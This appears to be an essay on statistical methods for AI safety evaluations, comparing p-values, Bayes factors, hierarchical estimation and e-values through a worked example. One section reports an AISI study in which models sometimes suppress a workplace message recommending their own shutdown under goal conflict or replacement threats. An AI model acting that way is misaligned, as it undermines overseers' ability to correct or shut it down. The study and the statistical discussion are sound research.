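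The formula helps when a developer's report gives a p-value but no counts. A reader can't compute a Bayes factor from the p-value alone, but can tell that p = 0.03 is unlikely to correspond to a Bayes factor much above 3.5. The formula gives only an upper limit, so a high result doesn't mean that the evidence is strong. Sellke and colleagues recommend computing an actual Bayes factor whenever the analyst can state an alternative hypothesis.

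### The proposal to move the threshold to 0.005

This arithmetic was one of two arguments behind the proposal in *Redefine statistical significance* (Benjamin, Berger and colleagues, 2017) to lower the default threshold. The paper had 72 authors, including the psychologists Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Jeff Rouder, who have done much to bring Bayes factors into their field. It puts the Bayes factor at about 2.5 to 3.4 for p = 0.05 and about 14 to 26 for p = 0.005, under reasonable assumptions. In both ranges, the lower figure is the Sellke bound and the higher one is the ceiling for symmetric priors.

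"Redefine Statistical Significance" also makes an argument about false positives, as in the example of the 100 filters. If one tested hypothesis is true for every ten that are false, at least a third of significant results at the 0.05 threshold will be false positives, even with perfect power. At 0.005, the minimum falls to about 5%. The paper also cites replication projects. In psychology, 50% of original findings with p below 0.005 replicated, compared with 24% of those with p between 0.005 and 0.05. In experimental economics, the figures were 85% and 44%, though from only 16 studies.

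The proposal applies only to claims of new effects, and results between the two thresholds would be called "suggestive". Many of its authors would rather replace significance tests altogether, but they saw no agreement on a replacement, and a new threshold is easy to adopt.

In *Justify your alpha*, Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues (2018) accept that a single p-value near 0.05 is never strong evidence, but reject the proposed remedy. They suspect that some of the findings just under 0.05 failed to replicate because researchers had adjusted their analyses until p fell below 0.05, which a Bayes factor wouldn't detect either. They note that the psychology comparison has p = 0.015, so it is only suggestive by the proposal's own standard. They also object that the Bayes factors of 14 to 26 are upper bounds, and hold only for two-sided tests of an exact null. This last objection is fair, because p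 = 0.005 gives a Bayes factor of about 11 with the default prior used below and a test as precise as the worked example.

They recommend choosing a threshold for each study by weighing the consequences of the two kinds of error, and justifying it before collecting data. This suits safety evaluations better than one threshold for every study, because wrongly announcing that a dangerous behaviour has fallen has very different consequences from missing a rise in it.

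*Why significance testers should reject the argument to redefine statistical significance* (2017) makes a more basic objection, that the proposal begs the question by judging a tool for controlling error rates by a Bayesian standard its users never accepted. This objection has force if an evaluator uses the threshold only to limit false alarms, because the 5% limit holds whatever the Bayes factor is. But most people who see p = 0.03 in a developer's report will read it as a measure of how strong that particular result is, and the objection is weaker against that use.

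### One Bayes factor, step by step

The worked example has an estimated log odds ratio of −0.664, with a variance of 0.094. The alternative hypothesis requires a prior over effect sizes, and the usual default is a normal distribution centred on zero with a scale of 1. The Bayes factor then compares how well the null and alternative hypotheses predict the estimate.

1. If the null hypothesis is true, the estimate follows a normal curve centred on zero with a variance of 0.094. The height of this curve at −0.664 is 0.125.
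2. If the alternative is true, the true effect varies around zero with a variance of 1, and sampling error adds 0.094. The estimate therefore follows a wider normal curve with a variance of 1.094, whose height at −0.664 is 0.312.
3. The Bayes factor is the ratio of the heights: 0.312/0.125 = 2.5.

In general, with a sampling variance of s² and a prior scale of τ,

BF10 = √(s²/(s² + τ²)) × exp[(z²/2) × τ²/(s² + τ²)]

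Here the exponential term is 8.5 and the square root is 0.29. The exponential term is large because the alternative can accommodate an estimate far from zero much better than the null can. The square root penalises the alternative for also allowing many estimates that didn't occur, such as a fivefold rise in the odds. Working from the raw counts, with the default settings of the software by Gronau and colleagues, gives a Bayes factor of about 2.4.

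A Bayes factor of 2.5 is usually labelled weak evidence, while p = 0.03 is usually called significant. Both results come from the same 49 cases of the behaviour, and they don't strictly contradict each other. A significant result is one that is positive on a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, whereas a Bayes factor of 2.5 means that the data should multiply a reader's odds that the training had an effect by 2.5. A reader who thought an effect was as likely as not should now put the probability at 71%, and one who started at 10% should now be at 22%.

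For a decision about releasing a model, the second verdict seems more useful, since it shows how much the data should change anyone's mind. It also helps the evaluator decide whether to collect more responses. If they collected twice as many and saw the same two rates, the Bayes factor would rise to about 18.

### What default priors are for

Analysts who know little about the likely size of an effect can use a default prior to compute comparable Bayes factors, and nobody can tune that prior after seeing the data. Jeffreys proposed the first default priors. For the size of an effect, he recommended a Cauchy distribution, which resembles a normal curve but has much heavier tails. Berger and Sellke found that the prior's shape rarely makes much difference unless the result is extreme, but they called the choice of its scale "particularly troubling".

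A poor default prior can have odd consequences. A popular prior for comparing two rates treats each as equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%, independently of the other. If an evaluator then learns that the old model's behaviour rate is 6%, this prior gives a 94% probability that the new model's rate is higher, before anyone has tested the new model. Gronau and colleagues cite a similar example about infected cattle in England and Scotland. Their normal prior on the log odds ratio avoids the problem by making the two rates dependent, so that learning one changes what to expect of the other.

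These defaults were not meant to be permanent. Gronau and colleagues list the use of expert knowledge among three things a good test of this kind should allow. They mention that website changes often move the share of visitors who buy something by less than half a percentage point, which an analyst could build into the prior. Their software lets users change the centre of the prior, its scale or both. Users can also enter a few quantiles, such as a median and an upper limit for the odds ratio or the difference in rates, and the software will find the normal prior that fits them best.

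Berger and Sellke thought Jeffreys's tests quite suitable if someone insisted on a standard procedure, but they preferred to publish the Bayes factor for a wide range of priors and let readers pick their own prior.

### Evidence that nothing changed

A Bayes factor can also favour the null hypothesis, which a p-value cannot do. Gronau and colleagues give the example of a programmer who rewrites a website's code and wants to confirm that the site still looks the same. Similarly, a developer who adds a safety filter may want to confirm that the model still handles harmless requests as it did before.

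Suppose the model wrongly refused 5 of 100 harmless requests before the filter and 5 of 100 after it. In a larger test, it refused 250 of 5,000 both times. The p-value is 1 in both cases, but with the default prior, BF01 is 1.8 for the small test and 10.9 for the large one. The small test provides almost no evidence either way, while the large one provides fairly strong evidence that the refusal rate did not change.

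A confidence interval would also distinguish the two tests. The interval for the odds ratio is 0.28 to 3.6 in the first and 0.84 to 1.20 in the second. Bayes factors therefore have this advantage mainly over p-values reported without intervals.

Evidence for the null also builds up slowly. The larger test had 50 times as many responses, but its Bayes factor was only six times as high. This is because many small effects predict an estimate near zero almost as well as the null does, and ruling them out takes a lot of data.

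Critics reply that "exactly no change" is not worth testing, because any training that alters a model's weights will change the behaviour rate at least slightly. Defenders treat the exact null as shorthand for a change too small to matter. According to Sellke and colleagues, this works as long as the range of negligible changes stays within a quarter of a standard error of zero. In the worked example, that limit allows changes of up to about 8% in the odds. With 50,000 responses per version, it would allow only changes below 0.8%, and the evaluator would need a test with an explicit margin.

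A related criticism is that Bayes factors conflict with p-values only because the prior puts weight on an effect of exactly zero. *P values overstate the evidence against the null* (2016) cites the statisticians George Casella and Roger Berger, who called this "biasing the prior in favor of H0 as much as possible". The Bayes factor leaves out the prior probability of the null, so the usual value of one half doesn't affect it. But it still treats the null as a separate hypothesis, and removing that hypothesis changes the answer. If the evaluator keeps the same normal prior and asks only whether the rate rose or fell, the probability that it rose is about 2%, close to the one-sided p-value of 1.5%. James Berger agrees that Bayesian and classical results are often similar for one-sided questions.

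The disagreement between "significant" and "weak" therefore depends largely on whether "no change" deserves separate consideration. Jeffreys thought it did, and like him, Gronau and colleagues hold that an analyst should test whether there is an effect before estimating its size. Testing first makes good sense for a filter that might never trigger on the test prompts, or an instruction that the model might ignore. It is harder to defend for further training, where an effect of exactly zero is hardly credible and people usually want to know the size of the change.

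## The case for estimating the size of the change instead of testing for one

Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, objects to both p-values and Bayes factors because people mostly use them to weigh evidence against a hypothesis that nobody believed in the first place. The objection applies well to further training, since changing a model's weights will almost always shift a behaviour rate at least slightly. In a comment under his blog post *I hate Bayes factors (when they’re used for null hypothesis significance testing)*, Gelman writes that he has no interest in rejecting a null hypothesis of zero effect, because he already knows he could reject it with enough data.

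*Abandon Statistical Significance* (McShane, Gal, Gelman and colleagues, 2017) adds that the usual null hypothesis assumes zero systematic error as well as zero effect. This matters a great deal when a judge model labels the responses. Suppose training changes only the style of a model's answers, and this raises the judge's false-alarm rate by 0.2 percentage points. With 100,000 responses per version and behaviour rates near 5%, that alone would typically give a p-value of about 0.04. The null hypothesis would be false because of the judge's errors, even though the model was no more dangerous than before.

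They also warn that statistically significant results tend to exaggerate effects. In a test as precise as the worked example, a fall is significant only if the estimated drop in the odds is at least 45%. If the training really cut the odds by 20%, every significant fall would overstate its effect more than twofold, and about one in 30 significant results would wrongly show a rise.

### What an estimate reports

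The alternative is to report how large the change probably was. In a Bayesian analysis, the evaluator starts with a prior over effect sizes, gives zero no special weight, and uses the data to turn the prior into a posterior distribution, which shows how probable each size of effect now is. With a normal prior of scale 1, the posterior for the worked example is centred on a 45% fall in the odds, and 95% of its probability lies between a 3% fall and a 69% fall. There is a 90% probability that the odds fell by at least a fifth, and a 38% probability that they at least halved. (These figures depend on the prior scale too, though much less than a Bayes factor does.)

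A developer who thinks the training is worth its cost if it cuts the odds by a fifth could reasonably act on that 90%, but one who has promised a regulator that the odds will halve could not. In *(Trying to) clear up a misunderstanding about decision analysis and significance testing*, Gelman (2024) recommends making decisions by weighing costs and benefits while allowing for the uncertainty in the experiment. He denies that this is equivalent to using a p-value threshold, because the p-value at which the decision changes would differ from one data set to the next. A very precise estimate of a 5% fall has a tiny p-value, but a fall that small may not justify the training.

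Estimation can also mislead. Gelman and Yao (2020), in *Holes in Bayesian statistics*, consider an estimate just one standard error from zero, which most people would dismiss as noise. A flat prior, which treats effects of every size as equally likely, gives an 84% probability that the true effect has the same sign as the estimate. They think anyone who regularly bet at those odds would lose money, because real effects tend to be about the size of the standard errors in the studies that look for them, and often smaller. An evaluator who drops the null hypothesis and reports "an 84% chance that the model is safer" may therefore claim more than one who runs a test and finds no significant change.

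### What supporters of the point null reply

Supporters of Bayes factors answer that no statistical model is exactly true. They treat the point null as shorthand for a negligible change, and say that anyone who dislikes it can replace it. *Jeffreys's Oven*, a post on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, which favours Bayes factors, notes that the method can compare any two models, including one in which the effect lies in a narrow range around zero.

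In the worked example, with 500 responses per version, replacing the point null with a narrow interval barely changes the Bayes factor, although it would with a much larger sample. The interval null is that the log odds ratio lies between −0.1 and 0.1, a change of at most about 10% in the odds. Under the normal prior of scale 1, that range has a probability of 8.0% before the data and 3.4% after. *Bayes Factor Testing of Linear and Nonlinear Effects in Additive Gaussian Process* (2026) gives the Bayes factor against such an interval as the first probability divided by the second, which is about 2.3 here. The Bayes factor against the point null was 2.5.

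The effect is exactly zero if an input filter never fires on the test prompts. But an evaluator with access to the filter's logs can count how often it fired, which is more informative than any test on the responses. The point null is therefore most useful to an outsider who can't see the logs.

*Bayesian inference for psychology, part IV* (Rouder, Haaf and Vandekerckhove, 2018) shows that estimating and testing differ only in the prior. Its "spike-and-slab" prior puts some probability on an effect of exactly zero (the spike) and spreads the rest over other effects (the slab). Suppose an evaluator gives the spike half the probability in the worked example. The Bayes factor of 2.5 then lowers the spike's probability to 29%, and the average log odds ratio moves from −0.61 to −0.43, so the estimated fall in the odds shrinks from 45% to 35%. Whether this improves the estimate depends on whether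 zero deserved half the probability. It might for a filter of unknown quality, but 35% looks too low for a training run that changed billions of weights.

Rouder and colleagues prefer the spike for most scientific questions, though they say either approach can be useful, depending on the analyst's goal. They also point out that Bayes' rule produces the posterior but doesn't determine when to announce an effect. Advocates of estimation have to add their own rule for that, and some of these rules are poor.

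### Partial pooling

Estimation is more attractive when an evaluator has many behaviours, prompts or models to compare. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built software for this purpose. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a hierarchical Bayesian regression, in which each estimate also draws on data about related quantities.

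Suppose a developer measures the effect of one training run on 40 behaviours. Analysing each behaviour separately produces 40 noisy estimates, while lumping them together hides any differences. A hierarchical model treats the 40 true effects as draws from a common distribution:

θⱼ ~ Normal(μ, σ²)

Here θⱼ is the log odds ratio for behaviour j, μ is the average effect, and σ is the standard deviation of the effects across behaviours. The model estimates all of them together. If μ and σ were known, the estimate for each behaviour would be a weighted average of μ and the estimate from that behaviour's data alone. The latter would get weight σ²/(σ² + s²), where s is its standard error. This partial pooling pulls the noisiest estimates most strongly towards μ.

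If the fall from 32 to 17 concerned one of those behaviours, and the training had cut the odds of a typical one by 20%, partial pooling would pull the estimated reduction from about half towards 20%. The estimated reduction in odds would be 35% with σ = 0.3, and 23% with σ = 0.1, where the training affects all behaviours similarly.

Partial pooling is an alternative to the Bonferroni correction. When there are 40 tests, the evaluator shrinks the estimates that stand out by luck instead of demanding a smaller p-value. Luettgau and colleagues say their method needs no adjustment for multiple comparisons because one model estimates everything at once, but that is true only to the extent that the model pools the effects. Forty effects with separate, wide priors would produce about as many false alarms in one regression as in 40.

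HiBayES applies the same idea at several levels, since evaluators ask questions repeatedly, the questions belong to subject areas, and several models answer them. Success rates can vary at every level, and the estimates at each level use information from the level above. HiBayES mainly reports posterior means, each with the narrowest interval that contains 95% of the posterior probability.

In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had estimated success rates of 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. A simple average over all the questions would be about 78%, which is high mostly because there were more reasoning questions. The hierarchical model puts overall performance midway between the two areas. Its interval is wide because two areas provide little evidence about how Claude would do in a third.

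Several of the spreads, including the one between subject areas, have a prior that makes values much above 0.1 unlikely. For success rates near 50%, a spread of 0.1 in log odds is only 2.5 percentage points. The coding and reasoning example had thousands of questions, which easily outweighed this prior. But Luettgau and colleagues particularly recommend HiBayES for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, and they call these priors "mildly informative". That description is hard to accept for samples that small. If σ were 0.1, an evaluation with 20 responses and a rate near 50% would get about 5% of the weight in its own estimate, and the rest would go to the average of the others.

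Their rule for comparing two models is also weak. Under it, the models differ if their 95% intervals don't overlap, they are equivalent if one interval lies wholly inside the other, and the result is inconclusive if the intervals overlap only partly. In the worked example, the intervals for the two behaviour rates run from about 4.5% to 8.8% and from about 2.0% to 5.2%. These overlap partly, so the result is inconclusive under the rule, even though the interval for the difference excludes zero.

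The equivalence rule is worse. Suppose the old version showed a behaviour in 500 of 10,000 responses and the new one in 2 of 40. The interval for the old version's rate is about 4.6% to 5.4%, and the interval for the new version's is about 1% to 15%. The first lies inside the second, so under the rule the versions count as equivalent, although the rate could easily have doubled. Collecting fewer responses would make this result easier to get. A sound rule would compare the difference between the versions with an equivalence margin set in advance.

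### A study of 23 models

The largest application of this approach to safety is *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, April 2026), an AISI study of what makes models act in ways their users or operators would not approve of. The researchers built 11 test environments. In one, a model sorts workplace messages for a chief executive, and one message recommends shutting the model down. The unsanctioned behaviour is suppressing that message.

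Järviniemi and colleagues randomly varied 12 factors across the environments. They called six strategic because these factors alter what the model might gain or risk by misbehaving. Examples include a conflict between the model's goals and those of the humans, and a threat to replace the model. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant material and instructions to avoid misaligned actions. They collected 628,653 samples from 23 models, and a judge model flagged unsanctioned behaviour in 21% of the samples.

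UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* uses a logistic regression in which the log odds of unsanctioned behaviour equal a baseline plus one term for each factor. It reports odds ratios with 95% intervals and contains no null test. According to the paper, giving a model an explicit goal, or placing its goals in conflict with those of the humans, raised the rate of unsanctioned behaviour by a factor of roughly 1.5. Telling models not to take actions that humans would disapprove of lowered the rate, and this effect was also comparatively large.

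Järviniemi and colleagues compared the two groups of factors by how much each improved the regression's predictions. They averaged the gain from adding the strategic factors to an empty regression and the gain from adding them to one that already included the other group. Strategic factors accounted for slightly over half of the total improvement, and for between 30% and 70% in most models. This share didn't clearly rise or fall with model capability.

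More capable models seemed more sensitive to goal conflict, but this finding depended heavily on a few environments. Much of it came from one in which a user asks the model to send an email opposing a purchase. Recent Claude models often asked the user for clarification first, and the judge counted this as failing to comply. When Järviniemi and colleagues excluded the four environments where the behaviour was most open to an innocent explanation, the effects of goals and goal conflict shrank greatly in the more capable half of the models.

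The word "uninformative" can easily mislead, as the prior in this study shows. Each level of each factor has a coefficient with a Normal(0, 1) prior, so the log odds ratio between two levels, which is the difference between their coefficients, has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. That puts 95% of the prior probability on odds ratios between about 1/16 and 16. It also gives a 77% probability to effects larger than 1.5-fold, the size of the strongest effects found among the strategic factors. The prior is therefore a definite assumption about effect sizes, and a rather implausible one for factors such as the date.

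The prior matters little when a model misbehaved often and in many settings, because the data outweigh it, but it matters more when misbehaviour was rare or confined to a few settings. GPT-5, for example, showed unsanctioned behaviour in 678 of 7,557 samples, but all 678 came from one environment, so the other ten environments gave almost no information about which factors influence it. Järviniemi and colleagues left six of the 23 models out of the comparison of strategic and other factors because the results for those models largely reflected the prior. They were right to exclude them and explain why, but the exclusions also show that a regression will produce an estimate and an interval even when the data contain almost no information about the quantity being estimated.

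The study also pools more strongly than HiBayES recommends. When it combines models or environments, it allows a separate baseline for each pair of model and environment but assumes that each factor has the same effect in every pair. Järviniemi and colleagues describe a better statistical model, in which effects vary between environments, and explain that it would need many more environments to give precise estimates. Their 11 environments were variations on six scenarios. Six hundred thousand samples give very precise estimates of the average effects in those scenarios, but much less information about the effects in a new one.

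### Ten answers to the same prompt

The same problem arises on a smaller scale when an evaluator samples several responses to each prompt. The worked example had 500 prompts per version and one response to each. Suppose each version had instead been given its own set of 50 prompts and answered each one ten times, with the same totals of 32 and 17.

Let the correlation between the labels of two responses to the same prompt be 0.2, and let v be the variance of a single label. If the ten labels were independent, the variance of their sum would be 10v. But there are also 90 ordered pairs of different responses, each adding a covariance of 0.2v, so the variance is 10v + 18v = 28v. That is 2.8 times as large. In general, with m responses per prompt and a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

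1 + (m − 1)ρ

Statisticians call this factor the design effect. Each version's 500 responses carry about as much information as 179 independent ones (500 / 2.8). The log odds ratio is still −0.66, but its standard error rises from 0.31 to 0.51.

| Prompts × responses to each | Design effect | 95% interval for the odds ratio | p-value | BF10 (scale 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 × 1 | 1.0 | 0.28 to 0.94 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
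| 250 × 2 | 1.2 | 0.27 to 0.995 | 0.048 | 1.8 |
| 100 × 5 | 1.8 | 0.23 to 1.15 | 0.11 | 1.2 |
| 50 × 10 | 2.8 | 0.19 to 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.9 |

With 50 prompts, the result is no longer significant and the Bayes factor slightly favours no change. The posterior probability that the odds fell drops from 98% to 87%. Anyone who ignored the repetition would get the wrong results in the first row of the table, whichever method they used. For these data, accounting correctly for the correlation matters more than choosing between a p-value and a Bayes factor.

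A correlation of 0.2 between responses to the same prompt is easy to miss in a summary, but it shows in the counts for each prompt. If the 500 responses before training were independent, the 32 failures would come from about 24 of the 50 prompts. With a correlation of 0.2 and a typical spread of rates between prompts, they would come from about 15. An evaluator should therefore publish these counts, or at least the number of prompts that ever produced the behaviour.

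Correlations can be much higher when models work as agents. Luettgau and colleagues ran four models on the 165 tasks of GAIA, a test of general assistants, with ten attempts per task. Most tasks had a success rate of 0% or 100%. If every attempt at a task had the same outcome, ten attempts would provide no more information than one. For such data, Luettgau and colleagues recommend a beta-binomial regression, which gives each task its own success probability. It predicted the results better than a regression without that feature.

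To estimate an average rate, it is usually better to use more prompts and sample fewer responses to each. Repeated sampling is useful for estimating the rates on individual prompts. Kher, Wu and colleagues do this in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2026), which expands a 2025 workshop paper led by Rachel Longjohn. They sample each prompt many times and compute a separate posterior for its behaviour rate. From these posteriors they can estimate the average rate, the number of prompts whose rate is above some threshold, or the rate on the worst prompt.

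GPT-4o mini reliably refused most of 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark, but there was a 90% probability that it refused at least one of them less than 2% of the time. An attacker who found that request would succeed on nearly every attempt, yet it would barely affect the average refusal rate. The difference between average and per-request rates also matters when comparing a model before and after training. If the average failure rate fell from 6.4% to 3.4%, every risky prompt could have become about half as dangerous, or half of them could have become safe while the rest stayed the same.

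Kher and colleagues also found that single runs are a poor measure of reliability. An agent passed 17 of 27 GAIA questions in one run, but the most likely number it would pass more than 90% of the time was six. The comparison is a little unfair because a single pass isn't evidence of 90% reliability, but readers of benchmark scores could easily treat it as such. The method can also select the next prompt to sample by estimating where another response would reduce uncertainty most. This cut the number of responses needed by more than 40% on three of the four benchmarks, but by almost nothing on JailbreakBench at the strict threshold they used.

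Their analysis treats the prompts as fixed, so its conclusions apply only to those prompts and not to others like them. This choice can reverse the effect of repeating prompts. If both versions had answered the same 50 prompts, and the evaluator cared only about those 50, the variance would be about a fifth lower than for independent responses, and p would be about 0.016. That p-value would be correct for those 50 prompts, but a developer who wants to claim that users will see the behaviour less often needs an analysis that also covers other prompts.

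Treating the prompts as unrelated can also make the estimated average rate too high. Suppose an evaluator gives each of the 50 prompts an independent uniform prior, so that any behaviour rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. After ten responses to each prompt and 32 failures in total, the estimated average rate is 13.7%, more than twice the observed 6.4%. With 500 prompts, one response each and the same 32 failures, it would be 35%. Although each prior treats all rates as equally likely, together they imply that the average rate is close to 50%. A hierarchical model avoids this by using the data from all the prompts to estimate how common the behaviour is, and Kher and colleagues suggest that extension for future work.

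### One training run or many

An evaluator samples a training run as well as prompts. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so repeating the same method from the same starting model would produce a somewhat different model each time. The worked example has only one trained model, so all 500 responses after training reflect the chance effects of that run.

Variation between training runs matters if the developer claims that the training method works, but not if the claim is about that particular model, which is usually what a release decision requires. Suppose the effect on the log odds varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 (an invented figure). When the result is used to estimate the method's average effect, its variance rises from 0.094 to 0.184, and p rises from 0.03 to 0.12. Collecting more responses from the same model cannot bring the standard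 error below 0.3. Spreading the 500 responses over five separately trained models would bring p down to just under 0.05.

With only one training run, the data contain no information about how much results vary between runs, and no choice of test or prior over effect sizes can supply it. A hierarchical model could include variation between training runs, but with a single run its estimate of that variation would just be its prior. Repeating the training a few times is expensive for a large model. A developer who can't afford it can repeat the method on smaller models to see how much the results vary, or limit the claim to the model that was tested.

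## The case for e-values, which allow repeated looks at the data

Evaluators often look at a test's results before deciding whether to collect more responses. An evaluator might run 100 prompts through each version of the model, find p = 0.09, and run another 100. If the evaluator stops as soon as p falls below 0.05, each extra look raises the probability of a false alarm. When the training had no effect, a single test at the end gives a false alarm 5% of the time, but testing after each of five equal batches gives one about 14% of the time, and after each of ten about 19%. Patra and Jha simulated studies with 100 looks and got false alarms in 37.6% of them. With no limit on the number of looks, p is certain to fall below 0.05 eventually.

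An evaluator who knows the schedule in advance can use a stricter threshold at each look. With five equally spaced looks, testing at about 0.016 each time keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. Clinical trials often use such group-sequential designs. Unlike e-values, these designs need a schedule, and their guarantee fails if the evaluator adds a sixth look because the fifth was nearly significant.

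### A bet against the null hypothesis

Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen (2019), in *Safe Testing*, explain an e-value as the payout on a bet. A ticket costs $1 and pays a non-negative amount that depends on the data. If the null hypothesis is true, the payout averages at most $1, so nobody can expect to make money. A payout of $20 would therefore be evidence against the null.

Turner, Ly and Grünwald (2021), in *Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping*, developed e-values for comparing two proportions. In the simplest case, the evaluator chooses two behaviour rates in advance, say 6% before training and 3% after, then takes one response from each version of the model and labels whether it shows the behaviour. The e-value is the probability of the two labels at those rates, divided by their probability if both versions had the average rate of 4.5%.

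| Behaviour appears in | Payout on $1 |
| --- | --- |
| Neither response | $0.9998 |
| Only the response from before training | $1.35 |
| Only the response from after training | $0.66 |
| Both responses | $0.89 |

If both versions have a true rate of 4.5%, the average payout is exactly $1. At any other shared rate it is slightly less, so the ticket is valid even though the evaluator doesn't know the rate.

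The evaluator then bets all the capital on the next pair of responses, so the total at any point is the product of the payouts so far. With 32 cases of the behaviour before training and 17 after, $1 would grow to about $11.40 over the 500 pairs.

### Why the evaluator can stop at $20

If the training did nothing, an evaluator's capital averages at most $1 under any stopping rule. Suppose that more than 5% of such evaluators reached $20 at some point. They could all stop there, and their winnings alone would push the average above $1, which is impossible. So at most 5% can ever reach $20. This is Ville's inequality, which dates from 1939. In general, if the null hypothesis is true,

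P(the capital ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

The evaluator can therefore check after every pair and stop for any reason, and the false-alarm rate stays at or below 5% as long as they report a change only if the capital has reached $20. Like the p-value's guarantee, this one doesn't protect against a biased judge.

In the worked example, $11.40 is not enough to report a reduction. Dividing 1 by an e-value gives a valid but cautious p-value, here about 0.09. But the evaluator can keep collecting responses, and can report a reduction if the new ones multiply the capital by 1.76. A second laboratory could also continue the test, even if it did so only because the first result looked promising. Fisher's method for combining p-values isn't valid when earlier results influence the decision to run another test.

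The evaluator must fix each bet before seeing the responses it covers. Someone who chose 6% and 3% after counting the 32 and 17 would have no guarantee.

### What a bad prior costs

Naming two rates is the same as putting all the prior weight on one pair of values. Turner and colleagues also allow a wider prior, which the evaluator updates after each pair of responses and uses to set the next bet. They chose a default prior that favours rates close to 0% or 100% because it lets the bets adapt quickly in the worst case.

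| Bet | Final capital in the worked example |
| --- | --- |
| 6% before, 3% after | $11.40 |
| Default prior, updated after each pair | about $0.60, depending on the order of the responses |
| 6% before, 0.6% after | $0.00006 |

An evaluator who expected a tenfold cut would have lost almost everything, and one who used the default prior would have lost some of the stake while learning that the behaviour was rare. Yet all three had the same 5% limit on false alarms. A badly chosen prior makes a real change harder to detect, but it doesn't raise the chance of a false alarm above that limit. A regulator could therefore accept a result based on a developer's own prior without agreeing with that prior, provided the developer had committed to it in advance.

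A good prior can help a lot when events are rare. Turner and colleagues reanalysed a Swedish trial of when to induce labour, which its organisers stopped after six stillbirths among 1,379 women in the 42-week group and none among 1,381 in the 41-week group. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.015, but it wrongly assumes that the sample size was fixed. Turner and colleagues took their expected rates from a large earlier meta-analysis. With those rates, each stillbirth in the 42-week group nearly doubles the capital, so the fifth takes it past $20. They chose the bet after the trial had ended, so the example illustrates the method but isn't a valid test of that trial.

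### When a Bayes factor is an e-value

The payouts above have the same form as Bayes factors. If the null hypothesis fully specifies the probability of every outcome, any Bayes factor with a prior fixed in advance is an e-value. Its average under the null is

Σ p(data | null) × p(data | alternative) / p(data | null) = Σ p(data | alternative) = 1

The Bayes factor of 2.5 in the worked example is an e-value, to the extent that the normal approximation holds, because its null hypothesis fixes the log odds ratio at zero and leaves no parameter unknown.

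The null hypothesis for the raw counts is only that both versions share some unknown rate, so an e-value must average at most 1 under the null whatever that rate is. An ordinary Bayes factor averages 1 only over the prior for the shared rate. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) point out in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* that validity at every rate is a strictly stronger requirement.

For example, suppose an analyst gives every unknown rate a uniform prior and collects one response from each version. The Bayes factor is 1.5 if the labels differ and 0.75 if they agree. If the shared rate is 50%, the labels differ half the time, so the Bayes factor averages 1.125. With many responses the average approaches 2, so a threshold of 20 guarantees a false alarm rate of at most 10%, rather than 5%, even with only one look. If the shared rate is 5%, the average over many responses is only about 0.2,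 and the same threshold is stricter than necessary.

Turner and colleagues found that, among the default Bayes factors for two-by-two tables based on work by Gunel and Dickey, none of the versions that fit this design is an e-value. Grünwald and colleagues proved that an analyst can always turn a prior for the alternative into an e-value by choosing a matching prior for the null, though a Bayesian may find that prior strange.

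### Two meanings of "safe"

Statisticians disagree about whether Bayes factors allow repeated looks, largely because they mean different things by "allow". In *Optional stopping: No problem for Bayesians* (2014), Jeff Rouder argued that they do, in the sense that the reported odds are correct no matter when the analyst stops. If half of a large set of training runs had no effect and the other half had effects distributed exactly as the prior assumes, then five in six of the tests that stopped at a Bayes factor of 5 would involve a real effect, whatever the stopping rule.

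Rianne de Heide and Peter Grünwald replied in *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2021) that this result holds on average over the prior. Analysts often choose default priors for convenience, without believing that real effects follow them. De Heide and Grünwald want guarantees that hold for every value of the unknown quantities, such as every possible shared rate. Patra and Jha agree that some widely used default priors can fail to provide such guarantees, and recommend simulating a Bayes factor's error rates before monitoring it.

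Both sides are right about the property they describe. Rouder's property suits a reader who accepts the prior and wants to know how far to change their mind. A regulator who wants to limit how often useless interventions pass needs the stronger guarantee and a high threshold. If an evaluator stops as soon as a Bayes factor reaches 3, the usual start of "moderate" evidence, a useless intervention could pass up to one time in three, even when the Bayes factor is a valid e-value.

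### The cost in power

A test that stays valid at every possible stopping point can't also be the most powerful test at one particular sample size. A fixed-sample test at the 5% level requires an estimate at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. In a test as precise as the worked example, an e-value based on the normal prior of scale 1 reaches 20 only at about 3.0 standard errors. Grünwald and colleagues describe e-values tuned to a planned sample size that need about 2.7. The worked example's estimate is 2.16 standard errors from zero, which is enough for the fixed-sample test but not for either e-value.

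Patra and Jha measured how much statistical power is lost by monitoring with e-values, using simulated trials with a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations. With 200 people per group, a fixed-sample test detected the effect 52% of the time, while monitoring with e-values had detected it by that point in only 17% to 21% of trials, depending on the prior. With 400 per group, the figures were about 81% and 48%. The e-values gave false alarms only about 2% of the time, below the permitted 5%, partly because the simulated monitoring ended at 1,000 per group, while Ville's inequality covers monitoring that never ends.

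Stopping early recovers some of this loss. Suppose the true rates are 6.4% and 3.4%, and the evaluator happens to bet on exactly those. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, the evaluator would have to plan for about 900 responses per version but would use only about 530 on average. A fixed-sample test that was also one-sided would need about 640 every time. In simulations, Turner and colleagues found that even with their default prior, the average number of responses was close to what Fisher's exact test requires. The default does less well in the worked example, where both rates are low.

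Confidence intervals that allow repeated looks are wider too. Turner and Grünwald (2022), in *Exact Anytime-valid Confidence Intervals for Contingency Tables and Beyond*, extend the two-proportion method to intervals for differences in rates, ratios of rates and odds ratios. For the odds ratio in the worked example, a rough interval that allows repeated looks, using the normal approximation and a prior scale of 1, runs from 0.20 to 1.31, compared with 0.28 to 0.94 for the ordinary interval.

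Testing many behaviours further raises the evidence needed to report a change. With 40 behaviours, the e-value version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure requires an e-value of at least 800 to report a change in just one of them.

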